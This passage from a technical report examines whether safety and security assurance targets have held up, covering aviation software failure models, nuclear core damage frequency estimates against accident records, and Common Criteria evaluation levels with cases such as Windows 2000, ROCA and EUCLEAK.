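This formula does not include the failure rate. A fault that causes frequent failures will cause its ten failures sooner than a rarer one, but the expected total has the same limit. The limit holds only if airlines ground the fleet after every failure until the attempted repair is finished, because more failures can happen if they keep flying. In Bishop's example, a manufacturer sells ten units a month, aircraft use each one 60% of the time, and the software fails once in 10,000 hours. A three-month delay before each repair then roughly doubles the expected number of accidents, to 0.021.

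Bishop divided this by 16 million hours of flying over five years and got 1.3×10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. His own formula for fleet growth gives only about 8 million hours, which would make the rate about 2.7×10⁻⁹. Both rates are close to aviation's target and far below the 10⁻⁷ that would result if nobody fixed the fault.

The benefit depends heavily on most failures being survivable. If half the failures caused an accident, the formula would give five accidents instead of 0.01. When Boeing rated MCAS, it in effect judged that most failures would be survivable. The speed of the response also matters, and airlines were still flying the MAX more than four months after the first crash.

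Bishop considered his numbers realistic, but they are estimates, and he called for research to check them. He also assumed that repairs do not introduce new faults. He recognised that the argument could be controversial, because the first passengers may face a much higher risk than the low average over the fleet's lifetime, and regulators did not accept such arguments. He thought it might be more acceptable as support for a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. In his example, even if that claim were wrong, there would be about a 98% chance that the software would never cause an accident.

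### The case for the assurance process

Daniels and Tudor credit the development standards. They report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. Their claim does not cover crashes to which software contributed while meeting its requirements. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw after its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust, which help an aircraft stop. The requirements allowed them only once both main landing gear legs registered weight. In 2007, another A320 overran the runway in São Paulo with one thrust reverser out of action. The pilot had put only one thrust lever into reverse, but the software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse.

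In both cases, the software worked as specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the main weakness, and the record supports this. The record is weaker evidence that the standards themselves prevent programming errors, because no comparable fleet has flown with less rigorously developed software. Rushby found some of the flaws in incident reports so egregious that he wondered how they had passed DO-178B. He suggested that the companies' experience and culture might explain part of the good record, and concluded that nobody knows exactly how well the process works, or why.

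The early history also limits how much credit the process deserves. Boeing data reported by the Flight Safety Foundation show that fatal accidents fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969. The first standard for avionics software appeared in 1982, the year the FAA adopted the numerical target. Since 1969, the rate has fallen by another factor of nearly 50, to about 0.1, and the standards may have contributed to that decline.

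But airlines also installed systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such accidents had accounted for half of all aviation deaths, and Rushby says these systems have largely eliminated them. The systems depend on software, so part of the improvement comes from what the software does, not only from how rarely it fails.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

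Accident rates for each aircraft type, starting with its first year in service, would be a good test of whether the assurance process accounts for most of aviation's safety. If it does, a new type should be about as safe in its first year as in its tenth, but if experience or repairs matter more, the early years should be worse. Researchers would have to compare similar airlines in the same region, because accident rates differ between regions by far more than certification can explain. IATA's five-year average for jets is 5.37 accidents per million flights in Africa and 0.14 in North Asia.

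Such a test would not separate Downer's explanation from Bishop's, since both predict that an aircraft type will get safer with time. Researchers could instead compare new functions with older ones on the same aircraft. If Downer is right, dangerous failures should be concentrated in the new functions. To test Bishop's explanation, they could use airworthiness directives to count the dangerous software faults that engineers have found, then establish how many failures each fault caused before it was repaired and how many of those failures led to accidents. If a high proportion did, luck or something outside Bishop's model must have kept the number of accidents down.

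Measuring the effect of the assurance levels would require comparing functions of similar novelty and flying time whose developers worked to different levels. If Level A software caused no fewer incidents than Level C software, it would be hard to argue that the extra work improved safety. The comparison would also have to count failures caused by bad requirements, including the kind that caused the 737 MAX crashes.

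## Have nuclear plants met their core-damage goals?

The world has far less experience operating reactors than airliners. It has accumulated roughly 21,000 reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year. But the main American goal, at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, is also much less demanding than aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the record is just long enough to compare with it. The result depends on which accidents one counts and how relevant old accidents are to the plants running now.

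### How the US goals fit together

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in 1986, following recommendations from the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Under these goals, a plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby, and nuclear power should be no riskier to society than competing ways of generating electricity. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) quotes two numerical objectives for these goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. For example, if other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, reactor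 accidents should add a yearly risk of no more than 1 in 2 million.

Checking these objectives directly takes a lot of work, because an analyst has to estimate how much radioactive material would escape, where it would go and whom it would harm. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a 2016 NRC staff report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, describes both. Core damage frequency (CDF) stands in for the cancer objective, and its goal is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Large early release frequency (LERF) stands in for the objective on prompt deaths, and its goal is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. LERF covers releases large and fast enough to harm people before emergency measures such as evacuation take effect.

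Core damage means that enough fuel has overheated to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped, but the material often doesn't escape. Three Mile Island released less than 1/200,000 as much radioactive iodine as the Fukushima reactors did in 2011. This is partly why Travers, then the NRC's executive director for operations, thought a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ could be stricter than the health objectives for most plants, so that a plant could miss the core-damage goal and still meet the health objectives behind it.

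None of these numbers is a licence limit. In 1990, the NRC told its staff to use the goals when writing general rules, not when deciding individual licences. By law, a plant must provide "adequate protection", which the NRC judges from the plant's design, construction, maintenance and compliance with the rules, as well as from risk estimates. In 1998, the NRC's advisory committee suggested adding an upper limit above which the NRC would act immediately. That would have given the United States something like Britain's two lines, with costs and benefits weighed between them. Travers recommended against it because the rules on improving existing plants already had a similar structure, although without a numerical limit.

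An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and the agency has since given risk estimates a larger role. In March 2026, it finalised Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Applicants under Part 53 propose their own risk measures and targets (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The fixed safety criteria are maximum radiation doses in particular accidents (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*).

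A second proposal, from July 2026, concerns the changes that operators may make to a plant without asking the NRC first. They could justify a change by calculating that it adds less than 5×10⁻⁷ to the CDF and that the total stays below 10⁻⁴. The corresponding figures for LERF are 5×10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Operators would then have to meet the goals to justify changes this way, but still not to hold a licence. In the proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC denies any attempt to "re-license plants on a probabilistic basis". The NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing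 Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One Rule*.

### From an event tree to a core damage frequency

A reactor's CDF comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines component failure rates and accident sequences. The analyst starts with a disturbance, identifies the safety systems that must respond, and draws an event tree, a diagram of what happens as each system works or fails.

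Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once in 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Diesel generators should then start and power the cooling pumps. If the diesels fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core until its batteries run out, by which time the staff must have restored power. The example assumes these chances of failure:

- The diesels fail to start 1 time in 500.
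- The electric pumps fail 1 time in 10,000.
- The steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 20.
- Power comes back too late 1 time in 10.

| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Diesels start, electric pumps work | | None |
| Diesels start, electric pumps fail | 0.05 × 0.998 × 0.0001 | 5.0×10⁻⁶ |
| Diesels fail, steam pump works, power returns in time | | None |
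| Diesels fail, steam pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 9.5×10⁻⁶ |
| Diesels fail, steam pump fails | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.05 | 5.0×10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 1.95×10⁻⁵ |

The total for this one kind of disturbance is about one damaged core in 51,000 years. A full PRA repeats the calculation for broken pipes, fires, floods, earthquakes and many other events, then adds up the frequencies of thousands or even millions of sequences.

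Analysts use fault trees to calculate the chance that each system fails, based on records for its parts. They must also judge how much to allow for causes of failure that the parts share. If two diesels each fail to start 1 time in 50, independently, both will fail 1 time in 2,500. The example uses 1 in 500 because a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, might stop both.

### What the calculations have found

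The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants. It found that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, which engineers had concentrated on. It also drew attention to human error and to single causes that disable several backups. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident began with a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

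The 1975 study estimated about 5×10⁻³ core-damage accidents a year for 100 reactors, or 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor. Assessments from the mid-1990s put the American average at about 10⁻⁴, the same as the goal. Siu and colleagues later collected estimates for 61 reactors, most of them from 2008 or later. These ranged from 4×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and averaged 5×10⁻⁵. This average matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, because the 1975 study did not quantify core damage from earthquakes, fires or floods. Estimates have fallen since the 1990s both because plants are safer and because the models have changed.

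By recent estimates, American plants meet the core-damage goal, but only by a factor of about two on average. These estimates cover only accidents while a reactor is producing power. A French study found that the risk during shutdown can be comparable under some conditions, so including it could use up much of that margin. The estimates are also very uncertain, and most of the recent studies don't give a range. In older studies that did, the high end was usually about ten or more times the low end, and the range mostly reflected uncertainty about the model's inputs, not about whether the model was right.

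New reactor designs have claimed CDFs between 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. The lowest figure is one damaged core in 25 million years of operation. At that level, a small doubt about the analysis can outweigh the claimed figure, as in Strigini's example of the airliner passenger. If the claimed CDF is 10⁻⁷ but there is a 1% chance that the PRA has missed something and the true figure is 10⁻⁴, that chance alone adds 10⁻⁶, ten times the claim. British regulators cap reliability claims for software, which many of these designs depend on, in response to the same kind of doubt.

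Operating experience has largely supported some parts of a PRA. The NRC compared the component failure rates in earlier studies with operating records and found them generally consistent. Early analysts had to guess how often some disturbances would happen, and they guessed too high. But these checks cover only events that happen often enough for their rates to be measured. They cannot show that the analyst has thought of every important sequence or correctly judged how rare the worst disturbances are.

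### Counting damaged cores

The alternative is to skip the model and divide the number of damaged cores by the number of reactor-years. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, did this after Fukushima. He counted 11 damaged cores in about 14,400 reactor-years:

11 ÷ 14,400 ≈ 7.6×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

A world that exactly met the American goal would have had about 1.4.

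Cochran's list includes different kinds of reactors and accidents of different severity. The Sodium Reactor Experiment was a small test reactor, Fermi 1 was a prototype, and Chapelcross 2 was a small British reactor built mainly to make plutonium. The other eight were large commercial reactors, but in three of them, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, the accident damaged only a small part of the fuel. That leaves five severe cases: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. A 2012 list by Cochran marked some cases as questionable, and when Siu and colleagues left those out, only these five and Fermi 1 remained.

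The count of reactor-years also needs updating. Cochran's 2012 figure was 15,400. Around 400 reactors have operated in most years since, so the total is roughly 21,000 by late 2026. No operator has reported another damaged core since 2012.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year by 2011 | Rate per reactor-year by 2026 | 95% interval for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All damaged cores on Cochran's list | 11 | 7.6×10⁻⁴ | 5.2×10⁻⁴ | 2.6×10⁻⁴ to 9.4×10⁻⁴ |
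| Large commercial reactors | 8 | 5.6×10⁻⁴ | 3.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.6×10⁻⁴ to 7.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Large commercial reactors with severe damage | 5 | 3.5×10⁻⁴ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 8×10⁻⁵ to 5.6×10⁻⁴ |
| Severe accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 2.1×10⁻⁴ | 1.4×10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁵ to 4.2×10⁻⁴ |

Every rate is above the goal of 10⁻⁴. In the first two rows, the whole interval is above the goal, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In the last two, the interval includes the goal. If every reactor had exactly met the goal, the expected number of accidents by now would be 2.1, with a 35% chance of three or more.

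All three damaged Fukushima cores belong in the average because the goal limits the damage rate for each reactor. But the intervals in the first three rows are too narrow, because they were calculated as if each event were independent, and the same tsunami damaged all three cores. The best single estimate for large plants is probably about 2.4×10⁻⁴, with an uncertainty at least as wide as the last row's. This is more than twice the goal, but the record is too short to rule out that the goal was met.

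### The regulators' reply

Siu and colleagues wrote partly to answer people who thought such counts had discredited PRAs. They object mainly that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as "exchangeable", as if they had one design, one set of operating conditions and one level of risk that never changed. Even among American boiling-water reactors, the calculated CDF varies by a factor of 20. Operators have also changed their plants a great deal, sometimes after Three Mile Island and sometimes because a PRA found a weakness. The NRC made the same argument in 2015, when a member of the public wanted it to use the world accident rate in a review of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

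The dates support this reply. Accidents had damaged seven of the 11 cores on Cochran's list before the NRC adopted its goals. The other four, one at Greifswald in 1989 and three at Fukushima in 2011, were outside the United States.

The fairest test of the American goal would therefore use only American reactors since 1986. They have run for about 4,000 reactor-years without core damage. But a fleet that exactly met the goal would have had a 67% chance of such a record, and a fleet with five times the permitted rate would have had a 14% chance. By the formula for failure-free running, confirming a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year with 95% confidence takes 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for a fleet of 100. Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁷ for a new design would take 30 million reactor-years.

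The improvements since Fukushima are just as hard to confirm. Reactors worldwide have run for about 6,600 reactor-years since Cochran's first count. Even if severe accidents were still as frequent as they were up to 2011, the chance of seeing none in that time would be one in four.

The exchangeability objection is sound, but it applies to past years without accidents as well as to past accidents. Anyone who makes it must therefore rely almost entirely on a modern plant's PRA to argue that the plant meets the goal. Siu and colleagues accept that the worldwide accident count has some use, because a large gap between it and the PRA estimates, together with knowledge of what caused the accidents, can prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

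### Fukushima and shared causes

Fukushima is hard to reconcile with the argument that core damage happens only at early or poorly designed plants. Its reactors were an American boiling-water design and had been running for decades, so there had been time to learn from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The tsunami that followed was far higher than the plant's defences allowed for and flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment.

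PRAs had already identified this general kind of accident. American studies had shown that a complete loss of alternating-current power was a major risk, and in 1988 the NRC began to require plants to withstand such a loss for a set time. The example above includes a matching sequence, in which the steam-driven pump works but power returns too late. According to Siu and colleagues' figures, damage began after about 4 hours in Unit 1, 42 hours in Unit 3 and 77 hours in Unit 2.

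The error lies in multiplying the probabilities. In the example, grid failure, diesel failure and the late return of power have mostly separate causes, so they rarely occur together. A large enough tsunami causes all three, which raises each probability after the first to nearly 1. If such a wave reached the site once in 1,000 years, it would add about 10⁻³ to the CDF, some 50 times the total in the table. An analyst who left the wave out, or greatly underestimated its frequency, could get every component failure rate right and still get the CDF badly wrong.

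Siu and colleagues reply that a PRA does not predict the future. An analyst who ranks accident sequences does not claim to know which will happen next, just as someone who knows that seven is the most likely total from two dice does not claim that the next roll will be seven. They add that analysts may omit a sequence because nobody yet knows enough about it. This is a fair defence against the complaint that no PRA predicted Fukushima, but it is less help to someone who wants to rely on the total CDF, because an omitted sequence adds nothing to that figure however likely it is.

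The difference in sites also only partly answers the point. Analysts at an inland plant in Ohio don't have to consider tsunamis, but they too must use limited records to estimate how often rare earthquakes and floods occur. The July 2026 proposal would make those estimates more important, because operators would generally not have to evaluate disturbances whose frequency, after allowing for uncertainty, is below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. If analysts wrongly put a flood below that threshold, nobody would have to work out how it would affect the plant.

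CDF also doesn't show how many reactors an accident might damage at once. Three reactors on one site could each have a CDF of 10⁻⁴ because of separate faults, and a triple accident would then be extraordinarily rare. They could also have the same CDF because one flood, expected once in 10,000 years, would destroy all three. Siu and colleagues suggest that analysts could treat such events with the methods they already use for components that fail together.

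Fukushima does not count against the second goal, which limits large early releases to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only such release in about 15,200 reactor-years, a period in which the goal would allow 0.15. Fukushima released about 110 times the amount of caesium-137 that Finland and Canada use to define a large release. But the release was not "early", because evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident and the first major release came at about 15 hours. The goals concern deaths, and Travers notes that they do not cover environmental harm. An accident can therefore force people from their homes and contaminate their land without counting against the release goal.

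### Whether an easy target breeds complacency

One argument from Japan is that easily met targets breed complacency. Once a company has calculated a CDF well below the goal, it has little reason to ask what the calculation leaves out, and a regulator who has accepted the figure has little reason to question it. Thomas worried about the opposite problem with safety integrity levels, that an impossible target would make engineers concentrate on satisfying the standard, which would also draw attention away from the equipment.

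American experience only partly supports the Japanese argument. In the mid-1990s, the average plant was at the goal, so many operators had no comfortable margin. Their studies led to real changes, and the NRC used PRAs to justify new requirements, such as the one on power loss. A PRA used mainly to find a plant's weak points can be useful whether or not the total is below 10⁻⁴.

The argument is stronger for new designs, some of which have a claimed CDF of less than a thousandth of the goal. Under the July 2026 proposal, the operator of a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁷ could make a change that added 4×10⁻⁷, making the calculated risk five times as high, provided the change also met the LERF tests and kept adequate safety margins and layers of protection. British law avoids some of this problem, because a company that has met a numerical target must still make any further improvement that is reasonably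 practicable.

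## What did Common Criteria evaluation levels say about security?

Engineers who calculate a core damage frequency assume that nobody is trying to damage the core. Computer security has to deal with people who look for faults and trigger them deliberately. The Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999, apply graded levels to this problem. Governments rely on them when buying products they cannot inspect themselves, such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. The vendor pays a laboratory to evaluate the product, and a national authority reviews the work and issues a certificate, which more than thirty countries recognise. Patel (2026), who used to carry out these evaluations at an American laboratory, estimates in *SoK* that the process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

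### What the laboratory examines

The vendor first defines which part of the product the laboratory will examine, called the target of evaluation. A document called the security target lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings, and the security functions that the vendor claims, such as checking passwords or encrypting files. The laboratory checks only those claims, for one version of the product in one configuration.

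A certificate's value can depend on where the vendor draws the boundary of the evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, where most buyers would expect an attack.

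Buyers could not compare two firewalls if every vendor wrote its own claims, so the Common Criteria provide for protection profiles, each a standard set of claims for one type of product. Government agencies and industry groups write most of these profiles.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) works out which requirements apply at each of the seven levels, and MCP Magazine's *Windows and Common Criteria* gives a shorter description. The main additions at each level are as follows.

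| Level | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators check that the security functions work as described |
| EAL 2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies design information and tests some of the interfaces to the security functions |
| EAL 3 | Methodically tested and checked | The developer tests all of those interfaces, and evaluators check security at the development site |
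| EAL 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The developer supplies source code, and evaluators make their own search for vulnerabilities |
| EAL 5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Specialised security engineering, with tests of every module |
| EAL 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of part of the security requirements, and a modular, layered design |
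| EAL 7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification, and a proof that the design conforms to it |

Even at EAL 7, the proof covers the design, not the finished code. A programmer could still make a mistake when turning that design into code, and only tests and reviews would catch it.

A higher EAL means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but the product is not necessarily more secure. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A vendor could get an EAL4 certificate for a program that very reliably paints it red. A buyer therefore needs to know both the level and the claims that the laboratory checked.

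### Why an EAL has no failure rate

Safety integrity levels come with bands of failure rates, but EALs do not, because the frequency of a security failure depends on what attackers choose to do. Suppose a login program has a fault that admits anyone who types one particular string out of a trillion. If users typed strings at random, a thousand an hour, the fault would let somebody in at a rate of:

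10⁻¹² × 1,000 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

That would meet aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition. But an attacker who finds the string by reading the code gets in on the first attempt, and so can anyone the attacker tells. Statistical testing fails here because attackers deliberately choose inputs unlike those in ordinary use.

The Common Criteria instead grade the attacker's ability, called "attack potential". Evaluators look for weaknesses that an attacker with a stated potential could exploit. According to Patel, an attacker with basic potential has limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. At the higher levels, evaluators claim that a product resists people with much more. Buyers can compare this with the attackers they expect, but it doesn't show how likely a break-in is. It also depends on the evaluators thinking of the attacks such an attacker would try. For example, researchers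 defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

### Windows 2000

Windows 2000 received an EAL 4 certificate on 25 October 2002. Microsoft had spent three years and millions of dollars on the evaluation, according to Matyáš's *Common Criteria (for Information Technology Security Evaluation)*. The certificate covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on particular Compaq and Dell computers. The laboratory did not evaluate email services, web-based applications, the firewall or Terminal Services, which let people use the system remotely.

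The laboratory used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency issued in 1999. It assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and requires protection only against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It expressly excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. It also assumes that every other computer the system communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules, which is never true of a computer on the internet.

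Shapiro, who researched operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, took these assumptions to mean that users should keep the machine off the internet, not run email, and install only software from developers they trust completely. He saw little point in a more demanding evaluation, because it would only have made people surer that Windows met an inadequate standard. He acknowledged that the profile was the most complete then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix systems did no better.

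He also criticised EAL 4 itself, comparing it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is present but never checks the numbers. He wrote that evaluators at this level did not have to examine the software at all. The second claim seems too strong, because in the edition that Graydon and Kelly analysed, a developer must supply source code from EAL 4 upwards. For later versions of Windows, Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4* claims that the laboratory tested at the level of source code. Neither point weakens his criticism of the profile.

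Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification describes it as independent evidence that Windows 2000's security functions work, along with guidance for setting them up. Microsoft did not claim that the product had no vulnerabilities. It also had its procedures for tracking and correcting security flaws evaluated, which EAL 4 did not require. It pointed out that the standard's drafters meant EAL 5 to 7 for products built with specialised security techniques, so EAL 4 was the highest level suitable for an ordinary commercial product. Ray Potter, who had run a vendor's certification programme, later said in an online discussion that many government customers required this profile, so Microsoft could hardly be blamed for using it. MCP Magazine concluded that the certificate showed Windows 2000 to be "securable", meaning that a careful administrator could make it secure.

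Microsoft kept issuing security patches after Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4. In a news site comment titled *Understanding the Windows EAL4 rating*, construx (2002) counted three new Microsoft security bulletins in the first twelve days of December, two of them rated critical, though not necessarily all for Windows 2000. Newer versions of Windows received the same level in 2005. In *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification*, Schneier (2005) reported that Microsoft's Steve Lipner called this significant proof of the company's commitment to secure software, and asked whether it instead proved that the level wasn't worth much.

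The certificate was still true after the new bulletins because it had never covered hostile attackers, but a purchasing officer who saw only "EAL 4" would not have known that. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, blamed a form of "grade inflation". He thought people in the Common Criteria community tended to exaggerate slightly what the levels achieved because they worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

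Shapiro expected EROS, a research operating system his group was building, to eventually reach EAL 7, the top level. But he thought the worst security problems in Windows and Unix came from their design, so a secure system would have to be designed from scratch and would not run existing software. A small system could therefore reach the top levels if it was designed for them from the start, but reaching them was impractical for the large systems that most people already used.

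### The argument behind the standard

Graydon and Kelly examined the standard itself by rewriting it as an argument that a product's defences are correct and sufficient to minimise the risk to whatever it protects. Each requirement became evidence for a smaller claim, and the smaller claims supported the conclusion. Graydon then checked each step of the argument for vague terms, hidden assumptions and missing evidence. He found 173 possible problems, compared them with the standard's text, and discarded 52 that came from the rewriting. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned poor explanations, and most of the other 33 concerned vague wording.

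Some of the gaps in the Common Criteria are surprising compared with aviation's rules. Developers do not have to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, whereas DO-178B required this even for software whose failure would only be "major". At EAL 7, developers must prove that the design matches the specification, but they do not have to check the proof by machine or show that any tool they used is reliable. From EAL 4 upwards, the source code must be complete enough to build the product, but developers do not have to provide full evidence that the delivered product was built from it.

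The Common Criteria also do not tie the level to the harm that a break-in could do, whereas aviation bases it on the worst effect of a failure. Whoever writes the security target, usually the vendor, chooses the level and only has to explain the choice. The standard's companion methodology accepts any explanation that does not obviously contradict the rest of the document. A buyer may insist on a high level for a dangerous use, but the standard does not require one. Graydon and Kelly wanted evaluators to ask whether more evidence would be reasonably practicable, an idea that British advisers had discussed for nuclear software.

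The count of 121 depends heavily on one person's judgement. Graydon was not a security specialist, and he assessed the main standard without the companion methodology, which clarifies some of the standard's terms. Graydon and Kelly did not try to show that any of these gaps had let a real flaw through.

### Certified chips that proved breakable

Chips for smartcards and identity documents are a better test of the scheme than Windows, because they are certified at some of the highest levels and their evaluators do assume skilled attackers. Evaluators still missed two flaws in products made by Infineon.

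The first, ROCA, was in an Infineon program library that generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. The library chose primes by a fast method that gave them a recognisable structure, leaving far fewer possibilities to search. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimates of the time needed to recover a key. A 1,024-bit key would take less than 45 days on one processor. A 2,048-bit key would take about 50 years on one processor, or about a month on 600.

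The researchers disclosed the flaw in 2017. CRoCS, the Czech research centre that found it, reports in *ROCA* that devices certified at EAL 5 or above had contained it since at least 2012. According to Matyáš, it affected more than a billion devices. Janovsky and colleagues later linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 others that referred to those 16.

Those references mattered in Estonia, whose identity cards used an affected chip. In June 2017, an incident report to EU members listed two vulnerable products, but the Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

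The second flaw, EUCLEAK, became public in 2024. It was in Infineon's software for another kind of digital signature. The time taken by one step of the calculation depended on a secret number, so somebody with physical access to the chip could take measurements and recover the key. Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to online accounts. Roche's slides, *EUCLEAK*, show that the maker of the device's chip advertised that chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL 6. NinjaLab reports that the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

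If each of those evaluations had had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it is:

0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 4,600

So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is plausible because smartcard makers build new products from already certified layers. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of references between certified products, attributes this practice to the savings from reuse. A laboratory evaluating a new card may then rely on an earlier laboratory's work on the chip inside it, so 80 certificates could represent only a few fresh examinations of the same code.

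Reuse also allows mistakes that no single evaluation would catch. Another group of flaws, Minerva, affected a certified card that used another company's certified cryptographic library. The library had a secure set of functions and a fast set, which was documented as having no protection against this kind of attack. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. The chips that most other products depend on also tend to have the highest evaluation levels, and Matyáš estimates that a flaw in such a chip's cryptography would spread to about 70% of the products that use it.

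These cases do not show how often high-level evaluation fails, because flaws that laboratories find before certification usually do not become public. The chips were also difficult to attack. Roche first had to find a card with a similar Infineon chip that he could program himself, and study the software on it. But attackers who had found either flaw earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret, so the long period without a known break-in is weak evidence that nobody had found one.

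### Do higher levels go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Janovsky and colleagues analysed the documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, about 30% of which were still active. They used a program to match the certified products by name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. It linked 362 certificates, or about 7%, to at least one known vulnerability. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public only after the product had been certified.

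They then measured whether products with higher EALs had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used rank correlation, which is −1 if a higher level always goes with a lower value and 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlation was −0.02 for the number of vulnerabilities, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.28 for their average severity, which is a modest but statistically clear tendency. The individual requirements that make up the levels gave similar results. Six of the nine tested, including test coverage and vulnerability assessment, were associated with lower severity.

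Thorough evaluation may catch the worst mistakes but leave many smaller ones. Janovsky and colleagues suggest something like this, but the data can't confirm it. A company willing to pay for a high level may write better software anyway. The types of product also tend to differ between levels. A widely used operating system attracts far more researchers than a specialised device, so the number of known vulnerabilities partly reflects how much attention a product gets.

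In a manual check of 100 certificates, 89% of the program's matches were correct. The program also counted every vulnerability in a product, even in parts outside the evaluated boundary. Janovsky and colleagues had to leave smartcards out of the comparison because that industry rarely reports flaws to the public database, which contained only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities. The study therefore provides little evidence about the products for which the highest levels matter most.

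### From general levels to product profiles

An earlier paper by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, found that on average only 14% of certified products conformed to a protection profile. Two databases could both have EAL 4 certificates even though the laboratories had checked different security functions in each. Even products that followed the same profile often differed considerably, because vendors could add claims of their own.

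The American scheme has since replaced EALs with "exact conformance". Every product of a given type must meet the same profile, without omitting or adding claims, and the profile prescribes the tests. For example, an evaluator offers a network device one encryption method at a time and records which ones it accepts. If the vendor claims twelve methods and the device accepts nine, the claim is false. Another laboratory can repeat tests like this more easily, and a buyer can see that two certified products passed the same ones.

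The drawback is that every product of that type gets the same depth of examination, however much harm a break-in could do. According to Patel, vulnerability analysis in these evaluations consists of searching public sources for known weaknesses and testing whether an attacker of basic ability could exploit them. The products that need certificates often face far more capable attackers. The prescribed tests also check requirements one at a time, so they can miss flaws that appear only when two functions interact. Patel's account is qualitative and draws on one evaluator's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, but he supports it with published profiles and evaluation reports.

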